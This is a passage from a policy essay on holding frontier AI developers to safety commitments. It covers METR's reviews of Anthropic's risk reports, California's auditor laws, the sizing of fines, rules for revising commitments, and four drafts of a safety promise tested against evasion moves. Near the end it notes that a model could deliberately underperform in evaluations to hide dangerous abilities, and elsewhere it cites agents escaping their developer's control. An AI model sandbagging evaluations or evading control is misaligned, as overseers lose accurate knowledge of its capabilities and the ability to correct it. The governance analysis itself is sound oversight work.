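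*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

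METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and those reviews show what inside access can achieve. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of the February report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The sources listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

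Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a similar criticism of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold for the speed of AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The company put the speed-up from AI at less than double in the public version, but in the private one it also conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed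 this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders learned of that doubt only because an evaluator had read both versions.

METR also made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took two and a half full-time-equivalent staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. On Anthropic's version of a standard capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so we cannot tell from the published numbers whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two.

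Most of the evidence that might settle the question is secret. METR lists in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of information are missing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the redacted material. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the committee's chair, accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

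Anthropic had more power over the October review of misalignment, which it could have vetoed or cut anywhere, yet it removed nothing. The difference is probably that METR had seen less for that review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on much more of the company's data. Redaction rights matter more as reviewers' access improves, because the company has more to redact.

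A law could deal with this by requiring that the redacted passages go to a public body with secure premises. Its staff would publish only their judgement of whether the redacted evidence supports the evaluator's conclusions. Competitors would learn almost nothing, and the public would no longer have to take the word of the evaluator and the company.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to step aside.

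METR's reviews are more critical than you would expect from this account. METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and has publicly questioned whether the company read its own threshold correctly. But it has agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can end its access unless METR has a legal right to it.

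### Who chooses the auditor

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also have procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. A verifier can redact its yearly report to the state, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

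No company has to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. If a company that has passed an audit is later sued over harm from its AI, the court may consider the audit but does not have to treat it as decisive. This limit is a sensible safeguard against the window-dressing that Krawiec found in corporate compliance programmes.

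The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to write audit standards. Under the final text, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers them when deciding whether to designate the applicant.

The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit, and the agency can remove auditors from the register for misconduct. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. A more general ban on relationships that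 impair independence might still apply, but someone would have to prove the impairment.

The word "covered" leaves another gap. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law, and the Governor of California describes the register in similar terms. A review of a purely voluntary promise, such as one in the White House accord, may therefore fall outside both laws. If so, a company could hire an unregistered firm to do that review and publicise the result.

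Even a registered auditor faces a conflict of interest if the company picks it. SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. But the company's decision to renew the contract can still depend on the result, even if nobody writes that down. Frontier AI has few large clients, so a verifier could lose much of its business over one harsh report.

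The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors for their mandatory pollution audits. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

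California could copy all of this. Developers would pay into a state fund, the agency would assign verifiers, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. That last step requires tests that someone else can repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also considers this important. A judgement about whether a model is misaligned is harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney, so the improvement would probably be smaller than in Gujarat.

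The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw the register as preparation in case the law later required audits. It may soon do so, since the governor has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws and the state's November recommendations would make independent verification compulsory. If verification becomes compulsory, the rules on choosing and paying verifiers will matter far more than under a voluntary scheme.

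### What a fine would have to cost

Verification makes it more likely that a company will be caught breaching an obligation, but the penalty must also exceed what the company gains from the breach. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Its highest fines, 7% of global revenue, are for prohibited uses of AI.

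By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. A company with revenue at that rate would take in about $40 billion a year, or $1 million every 13 minutes. Three percent of its annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, which it would earn in about 11 days.

Suppose a new model adds 10% to this company's revenue, or $4 billion a year. If the company ignores every cost except the fine, it will comply only when the probability of being fined exceeds the gain divided by the fine.

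| What the company gains from a breach | Value | Probability needed with a $1 million fine | Probability needed with a $1.2 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It skips an evaluation | $0.5 million | 50% | 0.04% |
| It launches one week early | $77 million | No probability is enough | 6.4% |
| It launches three months early | $1 billion | No probability is enough | 83% |

California would need to be certain of proving at least 77 separate violations to deter the company from launching a week early. SB 53's penalty can therefore make a company file its paperwork but cannot make it delay a valuable model. The table somewhat overstates the gain from launching early, because it counts revenue rather than profit and some delayed sales would still happen later. It also leaves out bad publicity and lawsuits. But it assumes the maximum fine, which regulators may not impose.

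A fine can also be tied to the gain. If an authority takes back the whole gain and adds a fine of *k* times that amount, a firm of any size will be deterred only if it expects at least a 1 / (1 + *k*) chance of punishment. Britain's financial regulator took Citigroup's £9.96 million profit from its bond trades and added a £4 million fine, so *k* was 0.4 and the chance needed was 71%. To deter a firm that expects a 10% chance, *k* must be 9.

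AI companies have reason to expect fairly low odds of detection. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents, so a regulator relying solely on public disclosures would know about roughly one in three.

The gain from skipping a safety test is easier to measure in time than in dollars. A law could make a company that released a model one week too early hold back its next model for ten weeks. If each week is worth about the same, this deters a company that sees a 10% chance of being caught, and nobody has to estimate its revenue. The length of the penalty would depend on when the company could lawfully have released the model, and the company would certainly dispute that date.

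### Rules for changing a commitment

A company that can rewrite a promise has little need to avoid it, so the rules for revision matter as much as the penalties. SB 53 lets a company change its framework first and explain within 30 days. A company should instead have to explain any change that weakens a commitment before making it, with perhaps 60 days' public notice. It could still strengthen its commitments immediately.

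That requires a rule for identifying weakening. One workable rule is that a change weakens a commitment if it permits anything the old text forbade. Some real improvements would also count as weakening, such as replacing a poor test with a better one, but a reviewer could approve those quickly.

The company should give its reasons for any policy change in a form that outsiders can check. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds and a different scope for redactions. That is a good start. The company should also have to state whether any of its current or planned models would fail under the old wording, so that outsiders can tell whether the change corrects a flaw in the policy or lets the company escape an obligation.

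A company should need outside consent to weaken a commitment, perhaps from the panel in the draft clause. The panel would judge whether the new text guards against the same danger at least as well as the old text. If it doesn't, but the company shows that it cannot meet the old text, the panel could grant a temporary exemption and leave the commitment in place. Anthropic could have sought an exemption for the protection against state-backed hackers that Karnofsky thought it could not build in time. The public would then have known which safeguard was missing and when Anthropic next had to justify its absence.

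No weakening of a commitment should apply to a model already in testing. Anthropic narrowed its definition of ASL-3 security in the month it first activated those protections. The change may have been reasonable, but under this rule it would have applied only to later models.

Companies will object that they would promise less if they could not easily retreat, and the thin documents they wrote for SB 53 suggest they would. So the consent rule should mainly protect minimum standards set by a public body, which a company cannot avoid by staying silent. For anything beyond the minimum, a company could choose whether to register a promise as binding or publish it as an aim, as long as it clearly labels which is which.

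Exemptions and thresholds should have expiry dates, with a stricter rule as the default, but safety duties should not. If a safety duty expires unless lawmakers renew it, companies need only block the renewal, and British banks have shown how persistently an industry will lobby against a rule that works. For a threshold, a statute could lower its compute limit tenfold every two years unless the agency publishes reasons for keeping it. If efficiency triples each year, that would roughly keep pace with the technology, and a company that wanted a higher threshold would have to argue for it in public.

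## One safety promise written four ways and tested

A drafter can try these methods on one promise before relying on them. A typical promise is "We will evaluate each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release." METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies commonly commit to testing whether their models are approaching dangerous capability thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues give a sentence almost identical to this promise as an example of a rule for frontier AI.

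A company could keep this promise and still release its model the same day the evaluation showed that the model can help someone make a virus. Each draft below therefore adds a consequence. Like the earlier made-up rule, the drafts are meant to prevent someone from running a potentially catastrophic AI system without proper controls.

The company in this example is invented. Its model really is dangerous, and the company wants to start using it without delay. The company has put the promise in its safety framework, and a law like SB 53 requires it to follow whatever framework it publishes. The example illustrates how the four forms work, but it is not evidence of how companies behave or how often each move succeeds.

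### The four drafts

As a precise rule:

> Before it makes a new frontier model available to the public, the company will give the model the 200-question Weapons Test. If the model scores 20% or more, the company will not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its filters.

As a principle:

> The company will not expose anyone to a frontier model until it understands the model's dangers and has them under adequate control. It must be able to justify that judgement to the regulator.

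As an outcome obligation:

> No model the company trains may give anyone effective help with a weapon of mass destruction, or enter an outside computer without permission. The company owes $100 million each time a model does either, whatever its own tests showed. The regulator may test the models at any time from ordinary customer accounts.

As a structural obligation:

> Nobody outside the test team may use a model, or a changed version of one, until the chief risk officer approves it in writing. The officer has no product duties and gains nothing from a release. Only the board may dismiss the officer, and it must tell the regulator why.

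### Six moves against each draft

The company now tries six ways to avoid its promise, all of which resemble things AI companies have done, though not always to avoid a duty. It might call the model an update, use it only internally, report a test score of 19.5%, or read an unclear term narrowly. It might also rewrite the framework a week before release, or keep the promise in a voluntary policy and publish a thinner framework for the regulator.

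The company reads each draft narrowly in a different way. Under the precise rule, it says that 10,000 business customers are not "the public". Under the principle, it says that "adequate" control means control as good as its rivals'. Under the outcome obligation, it says that instructions with one step missing are not "working help". Under the structural obligation, it says that the "test team" includes every engineer who uses the model and reports bugs.

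Each cell shows whether the company has met the wording, whether the effect is lost, and who could notice and when.

| Move | Precise rule | Principle | Outcome obligation | Structural obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the model an update | Met; lost. Outsiders who compare scores, after release | Broken; lost unless the regulator steps in. The regulator, when it asks for the justification | Met until the first incident; lost. The regulator's testers, after release | Broken without approval; kept if the officer refuses. The officer, before use |
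| Uses it only internally | Met; lost. Staff, at once; outsiders, perhaps never | Broken; lost unless the regulator steps in. Staff, at once; the regulator, if someone tells it | Met until the first incident; lost. The victim, after a break-in | Broken without approval; kept if the officer refuses. The officer, before use |
| Scores just under the limit | Met; lost. Anyone who sees the score, at release | Arguable; lost. The regulator, when it reviews the tests | Met until the first incident; lost. The regulator's testers, after release | Met if the officer approves; lost in that case. The officer, before use |
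| Reads a term narrowly | Arguable; lost. Business customers, on the first day | Arguable; lost. A court, perhaps years later | Arguable; lost. Weapons experts, after an incident | Arguable; lost. Staff, at once; an inspector, months later |
| Revises the document | Met; lost. Readers who compare versions, up to 30 days later | Met; lost. The same readers | Met; lost. The officer, before the change; the same readers afterwards |
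| Publishes a thinner document | Met; lost. Readers who compare the two documents, on publication | Met; lost. The same readers | Met; lost. The same readers |

The precise rule does worst, but partly because it is carelessly worded. If it applied before anyone used a "new or changed" model, the first two moves and the argument about "the public" would fail, and an inspector could still check compliance easily.

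The 20% limit is harder to fix. Suppose the model would answer 21% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, it has about a one in three chance of scoring below 20% by luck. If the company can try three fresh sets of questions and report only the lowest score, its chance of passing rises to about 70%. Lowering the limit to 15% would reduce that chance to about 4%, but a harmless model with a true rate of 16% would then fail a single test about two times in three.

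The structural obligation gives the earliest warning because someone has to approve the model before wider use begins, but that person works for the company. The outcome obligation depends least on the company's choice of terms, but it applies only after the model has done something wrong.

The last two moves defeat all four drafts. No form of duty can resist a company that is free to delete it.

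### What each draft would cost

The precise rule is the clearest for an honest company, which knows on the day of the test whether it can release the model. Under a principle, the company has to guess what the regulator will accept. The outcome obligation is clear about what must not happen, but the company can't be sure of preventing it. If its filters stop 99.99% of dangerous requests, it still owes an average of $100 million for every 10,000 such requests. It might respond by making the model refuse ordinary questions about viruses. Under the structural obligation, the company knows which officer to ask, but not what the officer will decide.

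The structural obligation would delay harmless releases the most. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If a developer changed its models 30 times a year and the officer wanted a full evaluation each time, the work would take 600 business days, enough to occupy about three teams all year. Each small fix would wait a month.

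The precise rule is the cheapest for a regulator to enforce. To enforce a principle, the regulator needs staff who can argue with the company's best engineers, and to enforce an outcome obligation, it needs people to look for failures. It can read the officer's approvals quickly, but finding out whether the officer ever refuses anything takes interviews and access to records. Companies can pay for this work, as they do under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, where large developers share the costs of administering the law.

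If the regulator is too weak to inspect anyone, the principle achieves very little. The precise rule works better, because SB 53 already makes large developers publish summaries of their test results, which journalists can compare with the limit. The structural obligation could also work if the officer is honest and stubborn.

A captured regulator would have to publicly raise the figure from 20% to 30% to weaken the precise rule, but it could weaken the principle by accepting a poor justification, and outsiders might never know. It could also stop checking customer accounts, or ignore the board's reasons for dismissing an officer.

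### A combined draft

Schuett and colleagues argued in 2024 that duties to test models should stay fairly abstract for now, because the best way to bring out a model's abilities varies between models and the developer's staff usually know it best. They wanted reporting duties to be specific, since governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. This draft, which a public agency would enforce, therefore keeps the testing duty abstract and the reporting duty specific. It would define "developer" by a spending test, as the earlier structural wording does.

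> 1. This duty exists so that nobody runs an AI model that could help cause a catastrophe without controls that would prevent that catastrophe. Any unclear term takes the meaning that best serves this purpose.
> 2. Until the developer has evaluated a model for every danger on the agency's list, only a test team of up to 50 named people may use it, and only to test it. The same applies after any change that could make the model more capable, such as further training, new tools or longer reasoning.
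> 3. The evaluators must try as hard as a skilled attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and must report every run. If a score exceeds a limit, or falls within the agency's safety margin below it, nobody outside the test team may use the model until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its controls.
> 4. Wider use also requires written approval from the chief risk officer, who has no product duties and gains nothing from a release. Only the board may dismiss the officer, and it must tell the agency why.
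> 5. The developer must send the agency its full, unredacted results at least ten working days before wider use begins.
> 6. The agency sets this text. The developer may add to it but may not weaken it, in this document or any other.
> 7. If a model gives anyone working help with a weapon of mass destruction, or enters an outside computer without permission, the developer must report this within 72 hours and pay $100 million, even if the developer followed every other paragraph.

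The EU code already contains versions of several of these paragraphs, and Samwald and colleagues also tell readers to interpret the code by its purpose. Under the code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for safety must finish a full reassessment before putting the change on the market. Changes that may require this include further training, new tools and more computing power at run time. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, instead requires each developer to describe how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The combined draft is stricter than both because it covers any change that "could increase" the model's abilities, so it would also cover a larger number of harmless changes.

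The EU code's principle on internal use is strong, and its timing is weaker. Companies may continue developing or using a model, including internally, only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the timing of the first full assessment and the report to the regulator depends on when the company puts the model on the market. A company that never sold a model might give it only the lighter tests that the code requires during development. The combined draft requires the evaluation before the model leaves the test team, even if the model is never sold.

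The code also requires a safety margin for capabilities that tests miss, but each company chooses its size. In the combined draft, the agency chooses the size, and the company must report every run so that it can't hide its worse attempts.

Under the code, a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a release and give the regulator unredacted access to any update within five business days. That makes a late rewrite easier to spot, but the company still writes the new text. The company may also send the model's full report up to 15 business days after release, if the regulator has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. The combined draft requires the results before use begins, when objections can still make a difference.

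American states have begun to address the problem of thin documents. The New York State Senate's text requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028, and auditors must receive unredacted versions of what a developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance, and that the public will get a summary and a redacted report. But an audit cannot add what a thin framework leaves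 out, so paragraph 6 of the combined draft sets out the minimum that every framework must contain.

### Moves that still defeat it

Developers will ask for exemptions for harmless changes, with good reason, because a month's wait for every small fix is hard to defend. The EU code has such an exemption, which lets a company skip outside evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must pose no materially different risk scenario, score at most slightly higher than an already assessed model on simple benchmarks, and have no known differences likely to raise the risk materially. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls this clause "pretty broad ranging". If the agency added one like it, a company that could no longer call its model an update could call it "similarly safe" instead.

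Even without bonuses or product duties, the chief risk officer could still approve everything in good faith. An officer who believes that less careful rivals will win the race may see every delay as dangerous.

The model itself could hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming in evaluations. Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to minimise this risk, but evaluators may not know whether they have succeeded. The developer could then follow every paragraph honestly and still deploy a dangerous model, and Paragraph 7 would make the developer pay only afterwards.

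A company could also avoid the obligation by moving. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the combined draft had a similar limit, a company could train a model elsewhere and use it there for its own research. No wording can prevent that without cooperation from other governments.

Finally, the draft transfers power from the company to the agency. If industry lobbyists persuaded the agency to set the safety margin at zero and remove loss of control from its list of dangers, a developer could skip the loss-of-control test, score just under every other limit and still fully comply with paragraphs 2 and 3.
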